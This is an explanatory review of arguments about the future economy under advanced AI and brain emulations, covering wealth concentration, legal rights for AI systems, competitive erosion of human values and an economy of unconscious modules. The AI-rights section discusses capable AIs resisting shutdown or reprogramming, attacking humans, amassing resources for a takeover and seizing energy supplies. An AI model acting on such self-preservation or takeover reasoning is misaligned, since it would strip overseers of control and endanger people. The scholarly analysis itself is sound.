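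Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For American incomes it is now 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think it could settle at around 0.95 once nearly all income comes from capital, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. In practice the rich save more and get better returns, partly because they can buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to make better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that without a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition,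 or to their heirs.

This forecast is about shares, and a small share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. That doesn't help people who start with no capital, but *Superintelligence 17* gives Bostrom's answer that charity or redistribution could support them with a small fraction of other people's wealth.

Others doubt that today's rich would remain the richest. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares present owners of capital with the landowners of the industrial revolution. Industrialists started with much less, but factories earned more than land and could expand much further, so industrialists soon became richer, even than landowners who kept all their land. Trammell and Patel expect much less of this turnover after automation, because the entrepreneurs will themselves be capital that people own and pass on to heirs. Their forecast therefore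 assumes that AIs remain property. If AIs could own things, the largest new fortunes might belong to them.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions, some of them false or even absurd. Secure ownership is one such assumption. A reply in the debate around *On Owning Galaxies* defends it as one scenario among several. According to that reply, nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. An AI that truly acted in humanity's interests might redistribute everything. Present property rights would matter most if AI did roughly what the company that built it intended.

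### Property rights for AI systems

Since 2025, several legal scholars and philosophers have proposed giving AI systems rights, partly to protect humans. The most detailed proposal is Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Under present law, an AI system belongs to a company, which has strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it if their goals differ. A capable AI that expects this has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would not help much on its own either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it permanently.

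They would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Humans and AIs could then trade. Each exchange would leave both sides slightly better off, and over a long period the gains could become worth far more than a victory. In their revised model, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because an AI that expects an attack does best to attack too. But peace is now an equilibrium as well, with much larger payoffs.

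War also destroys resources the winner would want. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. The same arithmetic applies when the sides are unequal. If the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only a thousandth of all resources, they would still prefer peace as long as humans owned less than a thousandth. This is a second reason AIs might tolerate modest human property while rejecting large claims, and it does not depend on the AIs fearing one another.

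Salib and Goldstein do not think this saving would be enough in the long run. They expect trade in resources to keep the peace only until the resources have reached whoever values them most. After that, the scheme works only if human labour remains valuable to AIs. They think comparative advantage could keep it valuable for a long time. Their example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at everything. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it might trade with humans, perhaps offering a vaccine formula, to have them maintain its servers so it can use every chip for finding primes. But if energy is scarcest, humans compete with the AI for it, and the AI does better to take the power supply and let them starve.

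Hanson's argument assumes much less about what humans can contribute. His ancients produce nothing, and the future agents respect the ancients' property because they fear what other agents might do. Salib and Goldstein mostly treat the AIs as one side of a two-sided conflict, so their model cannot show whether Hanson's mechanism would work. It does show how much humans would depend on remaining useful if that mechanism failed.

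In the online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Seth Herd asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib accepted that they might own almost everything, but thought total wealth could be so vast that even a small share would make humans immensely rich by present standards. Herd also asked why AIs would honour human property once they could safely take it. Rights might just give a hostile AI time to gather resources for a surer takeover. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger in their article, and would forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest that humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked.

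They oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, because AIs that coordinated easily with many copies might no longer have enough reason to keep the peace. Yudkowsky feared something similar in 2008. But special bans on copying, privacy and self-improvement would mark AIs as a separate legal class, and Grace had warned against drawing that kind of line. A legal system probably couldn't avoid it entirely, since a rule that lets everybody copy themselves freely means very little to a biological human.

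Other recent proposals share the hope that rights would give AIs a stake in the law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced systems a reason to cooperate. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the worry that rights would stop humans from shutting down a dangerous system. It finds no substantive obstacle in existing law, which already balances rights against one another and requires fair procedures before taking them away. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, and of the computers they need to exist. It comes closest to Hanson's view because it expects AIs to value the arrangement partly as protection against each other.

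All of this requires someone who can enforce the law. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers the harder case of an AI so strong that no third party can enforce a contract against it. Hanson's mechanism does not work in that case because it relies on other AIs for enforcement.

### What would make each side right

Hanson would be right if power were spread over many AIs that had different origins and interests and did not fully trust one another. It would help if human and machine property were hard to separate, for example because the same funds held both and the same courts protected both. Human claims would also have to stay modest and cover assets that kept their value. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends early work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space. If most growth happened away from Earth, people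 whose claims covered only Earth could end up with a very small share of that growth.

Yudkowsky would be right if a few systems held most of the power, if most AIs were near-copies that could verify one another's intentions, or if the AIs could single out humans so clearly that robbing them threatened nobody else. Present law already helps AIs single out humans, because it treats every human as a person and every AI as property. Yudkowsky's fear seems better founded than Hanson's confidence for AIs built from scratch under such a law. Hanson's case is considerably stronger for a varied population of emulations who began life as human citizens with property.

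Even those emulations would have to maintain the law for what they would experience as a very long time. A human who retires at 65 might need forty years of protection, which is about 350,000 years to emulations that experience a year every hour.

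## How could competition wear away what people value?

Over a period that long, the emulations who maintained the law might also change. Bostrom thought that even if the courts worked perfectly and everyone kept what they owned, the world could still lose most of what makes life worth living, because minds that cared about music or friendship would multiply more slowly than minds that cared only about output. His argument starts from the fact that people today have far fewer children than they could.

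### An evolutionary disequilibrium

Bostrom wrote that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited dispositions do not maximise reproduction in the world we now live in. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, and a woman to donate eggs, but most people do neither. Couples in rich countries often have fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would look after any additional ones. Bostrom's explanation is that people want sex and want to bring up children, but have no great desire for reproductive success in the abstract.

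If technology and society stayed as they are, natural selection would gradually favor people who have more children. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or develop an instinctive aversion to birth control. Culture could raise fertility sooner than genetic change. Bostrom's example was the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards high fertility as a blessing. Hutterite women had nine children on average.

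For humans this would take many generations, because a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about fifteen years to mature. Uploads have neither delay, so an upload population could reach in a few years the equilibrium that humans have avoided for centuries. The most common minds would be those most inclined to copy themselves and best able to pay for it. If incomes had also fallen to subsistence by then, an upload that spent an hour on anything but work might not be able to cover its running costs.

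### All work and no fun

In his "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, Bostrom applied this to things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, philosophy, food and friendship. People have a taste for them because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not always help. Bostrom suggested that the fittest way of life in the future might be non-stop drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers would be conscious, but their lives would contain very little that anybody would want.

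One copy of an emulated accountant could spend its evenings with friends, while another copy has lost interest in company and works through the night. If both earn by the hour, the second can pay for another copy of itself sooner, and that copy will also work through the night. This can happen without either accountant harming the other or wanting the result.

The process needs a few such workaholics to start. Bostrom thought it was safe to assume that some people alive now would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure for an advantage. Even a population without such people might produce some later, because uploads would learn, pick up new ideas and install new abilities, and any of these could change what they cared about.

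By 2014 he was less definite about how miserable the workers would be. *Superintelligence 18* summarises his later discussion, in which he notes that the economy would probably select people who like working, and that some current sources of unhappiness, such as injury, would be gone. Hanson commented there that poor emulations need never feel hunger, cold or sickness, and could live in what we would consider luxury. Another participant replied that the luxury would last only if it did not distract them, because emulations indifferent to comfort would outcompete the rest. Hanson agreed that the surroundings could not be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious.

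That exchange suggests a correction to the scenario. Competition removes whatever takes time or attention, so some things people enjoy could survive, such as a simulated view of the sea, which takes almost none of either. But bringing up a child or keeping a close friendship takes a great deal of both.

### Could play survive as a signal?

People do many things that have no practical use, such as dancing, throwing parties and wearing expensive clothes. Our Pleistocene ancestors had their own versions of these, so the modern disequilibrium cannot be the whole explanation. Biologists explain some of this behaviour as signalling. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear, so a peahen that prefers large tails tends to get a fit mate. If wit or musical talent reveals something true about a mind that is otherwise hard to observe, digital minds might keep it for the same reason.

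Bostrom could not rule out that costly signals would preserve some of what people value, but he gave three reasons to doubt it. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds might have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. A professional lender already relies more on bank statements than on the borrower's Rolex, and in future an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. Third, a costly signal need not be worth having in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast wealth, and future signals could resemble that more than poetry.

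The point about auditing seems especially strong for emulations, because an employer who doubted the auditor could simply run a copy of the applicant on a trial task. It is weaker where the buyer wants the display itself, as when an audience pays to hear jokes. Play might also survive because it makes people better at their jobs. Bostrom asked in 2014 whether happiness helps people work harder. If it does, some pleasure would survive, but only as much as made people more productive.

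### How small an advantage is enough?

The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose everybody earns a return of 10 percent per period on what they own. One group, which starts with 99 percent of the population, spends a tenth of that return on enjoying itself, so it grows by 9 percent. The other group reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent. The ratio between them starts at 99 to 1, and the two groups are equal in size when

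99 × (1.09 / 1.10)^t = 1

t = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.09) ≈ 503

After another 503 periods the original proportions have reversed, and the first group is down to 1 percent.

If a period is a year, the first group keeps its majority for five centuries, long enough for a new law or technology to change the outcome. If a period is a week, it loses its majority in under ten years. Growth of 9 percent a week means doubling about every eight weeks, which is slower than Hanson's guess for an emulation economy.

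The first group's absolute numbers rise throughout, and by the time it loses its majority it has multiplied by almost seven billion billion. No planet could hold that many agents. If there is room for only 100 million, and the two groups compete for the places with the same relative advantage, the shares change exactly as before, but the first group shrinks from 99 million to 50 million and then to one million. Its last member disappears after about 2,500 periods, or 48 years if a period is a week.

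Bostrom distinguished two senses of "outcompeted". In the first, the eudaemonic agents lose their resources and die out. In the second, they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. He counted the second as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents would have used for something more meaningful. On this view, a happy community of a few million is a poor result if most of a galaxy could have lived that way.

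A shrinking share is not always a loss, though, as Bostrom acknowledged later in the same paper. He wanted to maximise the total quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents possess, and he noted that other agents, such as property-owning robots with no feelings, could be beneficial on balance if they enlarged the total enough. In the illustration, it therefore matters where the second group's extra growth comes from. If the second group takes asteroids that the first would have reached a few years later, the first group has lost them for good. But the first group may be better off with a small share than it would have been alone if the growth comes from inventions that it can also use and would never have made.

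### Burning the cosmic commons

In discussing the competition over unclaimed resources, Bostrom cited a model of space colonisation that Hanson had built for a different purpose. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what a region of space would look like after colonists had passed through it, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He assumed that nothing travels faster than light, that colonists vary in what they want, that each colony decides for itself, and that whoever reaches a star first gets it.

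In the model a ship, which Hanson called a seed, lands at a star and founds a colony. The colony builds up resources R, pays a fixed cost F for a launching facility, and sends out more seeds at a cost of C each. Space is dangerous, so on average A seeds must set out for one to survive. Each colony therefore delivers

G = (R − F) / (C × A)

seeds to the next region. At the very front of the expansion, almost every star is still free, so G is also the number of new colonies.

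If G is greater than 1 at the front, colonists there could launch earlier or aim further and still replace themselves. Any who do so pull ahead, and their descendants become the new front. This continues until G equals 1, when the leading colonists are moving at the highest average speed they can sustain. Each colony at the front then makes an enormous effort just to replace itself, because on average all but one of its seeds are lost.

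The model also shows how much the leaders would spend on tougher seeds. Suppose the risk of destruction per light-year is constant and only one seed in a trillion survives a journey. Halving that risk lets one in a million survive, and halving it again lets one in a thousand survive. On average, a thousand of these toughest seeds produce as many survivors as a trillion plain ones. A colony that spent its resources on gardens would have neither the thousand tough seeds nor the trillion plain ones.

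Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. As long as colonists who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry to catch up rather than settle down to build lasting civilisations. This is a selection argument like Bostrom's, but the selection is for speed rather than economic output. Anyone who preferred to stay and enjoy a star would fall behind the front and have no influence on who reached the next star.

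Hanson said he had not modelled coordination or property rights among the colonies left behind, or how their preferences might drift. He also had not looked closely at later, slower waves of colonists who wanted different things. These are serious gaps in a model used to predict what happens to the things people value, because most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the front. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

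*Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. Probes that travel directly to very distant places would go through only a few generations, so competition among them might lead to different strategies.

### From RNA to Moloch

Other writers generalised the argument. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, began with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to infect anything or build a protein coat, so those that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the genome had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

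Sotala similarly thought that human nature depended on constraints that technology would remove. People cannot yet merge their minds, rewrite their own desires or copy the best workers. Once they can, those who give up more of their humanity may outcompete those who give up less. Sotala mentioned Bostrom's hope that a singleton could control the process, but expected all such efforts to fail and humanity to vanish eventually.

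The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a trait can disappear quickly once it becomes a net disadvantage. Spiegelman's RNA could discard most of its genes because he supplied everything those genes used to provide. An economy does not supply its members with everything, and it would still reward a great deal of skill. Bostrom had left open whether curiosity or affection would become a net disadvantage.

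In July 2014, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* turned the argument into a general account of why societies do things that nobody in them wants. Worshippers of the god Moloch were said to sacrifice their children in return for victory in war. Alexander used the name for any competition in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Once everyone has given it up, nobody is ahead any more and the thing they valued is gone. In one of his examples, rats on an island have plenty of food and make art. When the island fills up, a sect that abandons art to spend more time looking for food loses fewer members each generation than the others, and eventually no rat makes art.

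Alexander gave four reasons why competition had not already worn away what people value. We have resources to spare. Our bodies impose limits, since an exhausted worker produces less and a woman can have only one pregnancy at a time. Firms and politicians often win by giving customers, workers and voters part of what they want. And people can coordinate, through governments or by shunning cheats. He expected technology to weaken the first three. Machines could be copied until they used up the spare resources, and they would not have our bodily limits. A firm that employed only robots would not need to offer wages or conditions that a human would accept. He thought technology might help people coordinate, but not enough.

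This explains more about the present than Bostrom's paper does, and it also shows where the argument might fail. A reply called *Moloch* points out that the outcome depends on what it takes to win. A political campaign that can win on appearance alone will abandon substance, but one that needs a minimum of both to satisfy different groups will keep some. Similarly, the sociable accountant in the earlier example would do better in a profession whose clients insisted on somebody they liked.

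Alexander had borrowed Hanson's phrase "dream time" for our unusually comfortable era, but Hanson disagreed about where competition leads. In *Caplan Debate Status* he objected to the belief that competition tends towards hell unless strong moral feelings hold it back. He had argued that slavery was rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive. This disagreement was about which kinds of worker win, which is a separate question from whether we should mourn those who lose.

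The spread of agriculture is one large historical example. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes it as a change that competition imposed and nobody chose. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. The case shows that competition can spread a worse way of life across most of the world. But the spread took thousands of years, and the industrial revolution later transformed the farming societies.

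Modern countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. This might mean competition has become weak, but Assadi thinks the weakness could be temporary. For now, incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to select the institutions that suit it best. If growth and invention eventually reach their limits, both protections end.

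### Can people who care about the future wait?

All these versions assume that agents who care about something besides growth will grow more slowly. Carl Shulman challenged this in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that begin colonising space from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could behave like Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then create the lives they wanted.

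Their probes would have to carry an instruction to do this, but Shulman suggested that the extra goals might add only a billionth to the enormous store of technical knowledge a probe needs anyway. Engines, fuel and shielding would account for most of the mass, so the probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light, which is a smaller setback than an unlucky meteorite strike.

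Even that handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after some billions of light-years. The Eudaimonians would also have no reason to burn the last stars they reached, because no others would be within reach.

Shulman therefore denied two premises: that valuing something other than expansion must slow an agent down, and that the race lasts long enough for a very small disadvantage to decide it. In the earlier illustration, the first group could reinvest everything for 503 periods and still make up 99 percent of the population when it began to enjoy itself.

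One commenter objected that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter worried that probes would mutate and lose their purpose, but digital copies can be checked against each other and corrected. Bostrom had already accepted that such checks could make copying errors negligible. He was more worried about changes that come from learning, growing up or combining parts of different minds. A probe following stored instructions should be fairly safe from such changes, but a society of uploads would not be.

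Shulman's reply also works only for goods that can be postponed. A civilisation can delay building a trillion happy lives, but the people doing the work in the meantime can't delay living their own. If winning requires an accountant with no interest in company, then even a patient accountant has to lose that interest, and it may not want its friends back afterwards. The reply is therefore much stronger against *Burning the Cosmic Commons* than against All-Work-And-No-Fun.

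### Does selection favour patience?

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later became well known for his work on AI alignment, made a similar reply about evolution in general in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He denied that natural selection favours selfishness. He argued that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and resist rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves.

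He gave two reasons why history looks different. Animals do not plan for distant goals, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them drives that lead them to reproduce. Values also pass badly from one generation to the next, since children disagree with their parents and a foundation's new staff bring their own ideas. If people could build systems that planned for the long term and kept their goals, he thought, selection would favour patience rather than particular goals. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about politics a century from now use their influence to shape it rather than to win today.

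Christiano denied the premise that competition selects against what people ultimately care about. His optimistic conclusion also required people's long-term preferences to be mostly good, and he thought they were. He guessed that a compromise among everybody's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own, by his own standards, but probably not a thousand times worse. He did not expect self-interest to produce a good future without altruism. He thought it might instead produce minds that craved survival and felt no joy, or automation that felt nothing.

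*Should we expect the future to be good*, a later critique, disputes the extra premise by pointing out that fanatics are patient too. In one of its simulations, people who care about the long term and share Christiano's values start at 1 percent of the population and spread 50 percent faster than the short-sighted majority. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread 80 percent faster. The first group grows to just over a fifth of the population and then declines, while the fanatics keep growing. The growth rates are invented, so the simulation isn't evidence that fanatics would win, but it shows that selection for patience does not by itself select for kindness.

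Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had also commented on Bostrom's paper, questioned whether patient systems could compete. A mind that reasons carefully about the far future and protects its values from change might be less efficient than a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to work. Humans might build such a mind and find that it could survive as a singleton but not among rivals. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everybody else.

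Hanson later looked for signs that selection had already produced patience, and found few. If many investors took a very long view, their saving should have pushed rates of return down towards the rate of economic growth. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* he noted that returns have long stayed well above that rate, which means any nation, religion or family willing to wait could have bought influence over the future cheaply, though few seem to have tried.

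One explanation he considered is genetic. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so evolution should make parents value a benefit to the next generation about half as much as one to themselves, which is roughly the discount seen in financial markets. He leaned towards a broader explanation, that cultures have been slow to find reliable ways to plan for the long term and so remain mostly under the influence of genes. A reader thought ageing was a simpler explanation, because people have little use for wealth they receive in old age.

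Emulations would not age, and their copies would inherit everything, so neither of these biological reasons for impatience would apply to them. The selection for patience that Christiano expected might therefore begin in earnest with the first emulations, at the same time as the selection for tireless work that Bostrom feared. Christiano accepted that people's values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that his essay had not dealt with this. He put the chance that we would handle it at more than 50 percent but less than 90.

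## How could an economy grow with nobody left to benefit?

The workaholics who win in All-Work-And-No-Fun are still conscious, but in "The Mindless Outsourcers" competition removes consciousness as well. Bostrom had suggested in 2002, in a parenthetical remark about play, that the most competitive activities of the future might not involve any consciousness. His 2004 paper describes how that could happen.

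The story begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate a single mental module, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect it to modules from other minds. The modules may need training before they can communicate. Those that follow a common standard can work with more partners, which makes them more productive and creates pressure to standardise. Several standards might survive, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

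In Bostrom's scenario, uploads can now rent abilities instead of keeping them. An upload that needs to do its accounts buys time from a company called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Finally it hires an executive module to scan its goals and manage its assets, and stops making decisions about its own life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves. Bostrom compared them to people who knit their own cardigans, and expected more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time.

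If a whole mind costs $1,000 a year to run and a set of rented modules does the same job for $700, the price of the job will fall towards $700. An upload that insists on using its own mind then loses $300 a year. It can stay in business by outsourcing everything to the modules, but then little of it remains except its goals and its money.

Bostrom thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon. He cared whether the machines that replaced humans were conscious and had a welfare of their own, and he illustrated this with corporations and parts of the brain. A corporation contains conscious people, but we generally assume that it isn't conscious itself, and we close it down without regret when it no longer serves anybody. A neurosurgeon who cuts an epileptic module out of a brain harms nobody if the rest of the brain works better afterwards. A future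 that contained only things like corporations and modules would be "an uninhabited society", however rich and intricate it was.

Bostrom repeated the argument with few changes ten years later in *Superintelligence*, now comparing such a society to "a Disneyland without children". He thought the danger was clearest for AI built from scratch, which might be structured very differently from a human mind. He also suggested that pleasure and pain might disappear, because a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit description of its goals than with rewards it could feel. As *Superintelligence 18* summarises the point, artificial minds may lose valuable experiences if these are not the most effective way to earn wages.

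For competition to empty the world in this way, four things have to be true:

- Firms can separate the modules of different minds and make them work together efficiently.
- A whole, human-like mind has no cost advantage over the rented modules.
- The work does not require consciousness.
- Only conscious beings have welfare.

### Can firms take a mind apart?

Bostrom did not claim to know that the first two were true. He accepted that it might be most efficient to group abilities into bundles about the size of a human mind. An arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, which could make standardisation almost completely unworkable. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for biological brains, which cannot copy their parts at will or send large amounts of data to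 one another, and there might be no niche for minds like ours once those limits are gone.

In a footnote he pointed to the economics of firms, and in particular to Ronald Coase's 1937 article *The Nature of the Firm*. Coase argued that using a market has costs of its own, such as finding a supplier and agreeing terms, and that firms exist partly to avoid them. The same reasoning applies inside a mind. Outsourcing a task pays only if

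m + c < w

where m is the price of the modules, c is the cost of finding, connecting and checking them, and w is what it costs the upload to do the task itself. In the earlier example, the modules cost $700 and the whole mind $1,000. If connecting and checking the modules cost another $400, the hobbyists would win.

Common standards would lower c, but probably by different amounts for different tasks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, another of Grace's summaries, Bostrom thought that groups of smaller intellects are especially good at tasks that can be divided into parts and done in parallel. Bookkeeping divides easily, but deciding whether to trust a business partner may draw on memory, language and emotion at once. An upload might therefore outsource half its abilities and still be a person, as people who use calculators are. The catastrophe requires outsourcing to extend to whatever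 part of the mind consciousness depends on, and Bostrom gave no reason to expect this other than the general pressure of competition.

When Alexander reviewed Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, he expected employers to lobotomise and drug emulations until they were effectively inhuman. Hanson replied in 2016, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, that this underestimated how well human minds work. He argued that the mind's modules exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again. Mind-wandering, for example, distracts people from a task but also helps them find hidden problems and opportunities. Hanson could not see thoughtless workers being the most productive early in the emulation era, though he offered no long-term assurances.

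One of Hanson's readers answered that a company only has to improve one emulation slightly for its copies to take over an industry. Doing the same work with 10 percent less computing would be enough, and licence fees from the copies would pay for more research. After thirty such improvements, a mind would use about 4 percent of the computing it started with. Hanson is probably right about where this process would start, but his reply does not establish where it would stop. The reader's argument also does not show that the savings would come from the parts that make a mind conscious.

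### Does the work require consciousness?

Competition removes a trait only if rivals can do without it. It is hard to say whether they could do without consciousness, because nobody has established what it does for the animals that have it. According to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a 2025 journal issue on the subject, researchers have mostly avoided asking why consciousness evolved.

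*The evolution of human-type consciousness* (2025) gives some support to Bostrom's fear. It describes conscious processing as slow, prone to error and able to handle only one or a few messages at a time, while the nonconscious system handles many in parallel. An employer who could buy nonconscious processing without consciousness presumably would. But the paper's hypothesis ties human consciousness to a mechanism for innovation, which would be worth keeping in a competitive economy.

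Some theories hold that consciousness is unnecessary for most behaviour, or that it is a by-product of brain activity and has no effects. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) reviews these and finds no definitive answer, though it adopts the working hypothesis that consciousness has an important function. The by-product view could be good news for conscious minds, because if a certain kind of complexity automatically produces consciousness, there would be no competitive pressure to remove it from minds that need that complexity.

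Recent work on AI systems raises a similar possibility, that firms might have trouble keeping intelligence while discarding consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two are separable in principle, but finds that the features theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs. The strength of this evidence depends on the theory, since theories disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a system computes, on its physical causal structure or on the organisation of a living organism. In the paper's illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which of these theories one finds credible as on how one reads the evidence about the models. If a living organism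 is necessary, even a faithful brain emulation might feel nothing, in which case Bostrom's society would have no conscious members even before any outsourcing.

The overlap between these features and general intelligence is also less reassuring for modules than for whole minds. An arithmetic module does not need general intelligence, so an economy of narrow modules could be extremely capable even if no single module had the features.

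Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, doubts that greater cognitive sophistication will produce artificial consciousness at all. In his account, consciousness requires a system that maintains itself and has to settle competing demands under real constraints. An upload that has to earn money for its electricity might do both, while a module rented by the hour does neither. On this theory, whole minds are therefore better candidates for consciousness than the modules Bostrom expected to replace them.

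### Do only conscious beings have welfare?

In 2004 Bostrom wrote that most of us would value an alien kind of mind only if we thought it had a capacity for conscious experience. He and Shulman later acknowledged, in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. They cited the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who has discussed the moral status of AI that is unconscious but still acts as an agent.

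On an account like that, a society of unconscious agents might contain members for whom things could go well or badly. The arithmetic modules would not be among them, because they have no desires. The executive modules are a harder case because they pursue goals, but those goals belong to an upload who may no longer exist in any other form. If an executor can benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes, perhaps an executive module can benefit its upload, though this would be a much lesser benefit than a life.

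### A hope for new minds

Alexander responded to the Disneyland passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He was already fairly sure that brutal competition between minds that could edit themselves and each other would eliminate love, art and hobbies, and he thought Bostrom worried that it would eliminate consciousness too. He thought many possible futures led to this outcome, although he found singleton scenarios more likely.

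He nevertheless saw "a very faint glimmer of hope". He imagined the competition at its limit, with agents so small, fast and predictable that an outside observer would mistake their trading for a strange new physics. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, some patterns copy themselves. Similar patterns, made of transactions as we are made of atoms, might arise in the economy, evolve and perhaps become intelligent. No agent would have to do anything unprofitable, or even know about the patterns, so competition between the agents would not select against this.

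Alexander said the post fell into "total crackpottery" and that its second half should have been a science fiction story. The hope depends on intelligence evolving a second time from nothing, and the agents underneath might break up the patterns whenever they gained by it. But the idea challenges one of Bostrom's assumptions. He had considered complexes larger than a human mind, but set aside corporations and states because people generally assume that they feel nothing. If that assumption were wrong about some future economy, someone could benefit from it, though not any of the traders.

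### Firms that trade only with each other

Even if all four premises are true, conscious beings could still benefit from the economy without doing any of the work. A town of conscious retirees could live very well on dividends from unconscious factories. For the society to be uninhabited, the conscious owners must also disappear or lose their claim on what the factories produce. Alexander discussed that problem in his 2016 post *Ascended Economy?*, which was partly inspired by the philosopher Nick Land.

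He began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent business program, each time because it is more profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, railways and factories, and might even settle other planets, without any of it serving a purpose outside the economy.

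Alexander's version needs no theory of consciousness. Bostrom has to suppose that minds start out conscious and that competition removes the consciousness. Alexander's firms replace people with machines, and each replacement only has to raise profits. He thought that replacing a chief executive would take something closer to true AI than the algorithms of 2016, but humans would lose just as much whether or not that AI was conscious. The further claim that nobody at all benefits does depend on what the software feels, since software that enjoyed making batteries would in some sense benefit.

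### Who has the money?

The first reader to comment on *Ascended Economy?* objected that nobody can replace the consumer. Even if almost everyone became economically obsolete, a few million exceptionally rich humans who owned the first AIs would remain. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives a small example of what might happen if only the owners had money. Ten owners each want only ten fish and ten coconuts, or 200 units in all. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but most of that capacity sits idle because nobody else can pay, and the economy ends up smaller than it was before full automation.

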